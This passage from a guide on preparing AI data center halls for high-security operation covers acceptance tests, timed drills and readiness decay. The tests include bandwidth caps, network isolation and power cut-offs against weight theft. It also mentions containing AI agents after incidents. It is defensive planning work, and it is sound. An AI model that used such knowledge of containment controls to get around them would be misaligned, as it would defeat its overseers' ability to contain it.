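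| Outbound bandwidth cap | Send a 1-gigabyte file by every possible route | At 100 kilobits a second, it takes at least 22 hours |
| Isolation from outside networks | Unplug every outside link for three days | Cooling, power, doors and alarms keep working |
| Power cut-off | Open the breakers while the racks are running | The racks stop, and the monitors and log store stay on |
| Empty conduit | Pull a cable through it | The cable reaches the reserved room |
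| Reserved power and cooling | Run electric heaters at the planned load | Temperature and voltage stay within limits |

The tenant should hold back part of the payment until the hall passes its tests. Some of them need repeating after the racks arrive, because a crew may drill new openings for cables and pipes.

These tests show that the parts work, but not that a clever opponent can't get around them. The voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before an operator relies on them. It limits AI attackers to places where stray actions couldn't harm critical systems. An empty hall, with no weights worth stealing yet, is one of the safer places for such a test.

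### A timed drill

The SL5 Task Force's target is six months, which is too long for a company to rehearse the whole change every year. A shorter drill can time the individual steps:

1. An outside assessor announces, without warning, that a model has reached the trigger in the design basis, and starts the clock.
2. The company finds out who can authorize the work and gets that person's decision.
3. Each supplier gives a current delivery date for its parts.
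4. A crew fits the protections to one entrance and one row of racks.
5. Operators disconnect the hall from outside networks and run it under the strict rules for a weekend.
6. The assessor works out how long the full change would take, using the longest chain of steps that depend on one another.

Suppose parts would take 14 weeks to arrive, installation 6 weeks and testing 4 weeks. The building work would then take 24 weeks, just inside the target. But if background checks on new staff took 40 weeks, the hall wouldn't be ready until they were finished. The company could avoid this delay by clearing people in advance, which costs much less than building another set of walls.

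Closing a 100-megawatt hall for a weekend wastes about $2.6 million in hardware value. If the hall is new and fully booked, the closure also loses about $13 million in revenue. A company could therefore do the first three steps every year and the rest in the weeks between two generations of chips. Full drills would then be about four years apart, while mock attacks on US nuclear plants are three years apart, so a hall close to its trigger needs full drills more often.

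NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, and want operators to check and strengthen containment before AI agents resume work after an incident. The same check makes sense after a drill, since staff may have opened temporary connections during it.

### How readiness decays

A hall can pass every test on opening day and fail a few years later without anyone deciding to give up its protection. Suppose the six-month plan depends on ten things, such as an empty room, a supplier contract and a trained night shift. If each has a 95 percent chance of still being in order, the chance that all ten are is only about 60 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance for all ten rises to about 90 percent.

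| What goes wrong | How it shows | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Other equipment fills the spare space | The room has racks or stored boxes in it, or its share of power and cooling is in use | Yearly inspection against the lease drawing |
| Exceptions to network limits become permanent | The number of open exceptions and their average age keep rising | An end date on every exception, and a named person who must renew it |
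| Trained staff leave | The roster can't fill every shift with people who took part in the last drill | Spare trained staff, and training for new ones |
| Workloads come to depend on open connections | More programs fail each time operators unplug the hall | A short disconnection every few months |

If engineers get two exceptions a month and nobody closes any, the hall has 72 after three years. With a 90-day expiry on each, it has about six at any time. Staff losses also add up. If a fifth of a trained team leaves each year, only about half of it remains after three years.

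Dependence on open connections is the hardest of these to reverse, because it builds up in software that many teams write. A program may fetch updates from an outside server, or send its results to a customer's system, without anyone in the data center knowing. By the time the company needs isolation, it may have to choose between isolating the data center and keeping a product that earns money. Disconnecting the data center regularly reveals each new dependency while it is still small.

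An owner may have good reasons to release reserved space, such as having built a better hall elsewhere. The owner should record the decision in writing and lower the building's hosting limit to match, so that nobody later counts on space that is no longer available.

### A one-page checklist

| Stage | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | Does it state a capability, a set of threats and a hosting limit? | The signed page |
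| Site | Do the land or permit terms mention security after opening day? | Inspection and clawback clauses |
| Drawings | Do they show reserved rooms, separate cable routes and few exits? | The drawing attached to the lease |
| Standard | Does the contract name a standard and fill the gaps on buildings and shielding? | The list of added requirements |
| Lease | Can the tenant order a retrofit at a price both sides have already agreed? | The retrofit and downtime clauses |
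| Ownership | Do the promises bind a new owner or tenant? | The transfer clause |
| Construction | Did an independent inspector see every wall and floor before workers closed it? | Signed hold points and photographs |
| Chips | Has the owner told suppliers what the next generation needs? | Dated requests and replies |
| Acceptance | Did the hall pass with its outside links unplugged? | Test results, including failures |
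| Drill | How many weeks would full protection take today? | The outside assessor's timing |
| Upkeep | Are the rooms empty, the exceptions few and the shifts fully trained? | This year's inspection and staff roster |
| Hosting | Who can stop a model from moving in before the protection works? | A named person with the authority to refuse |
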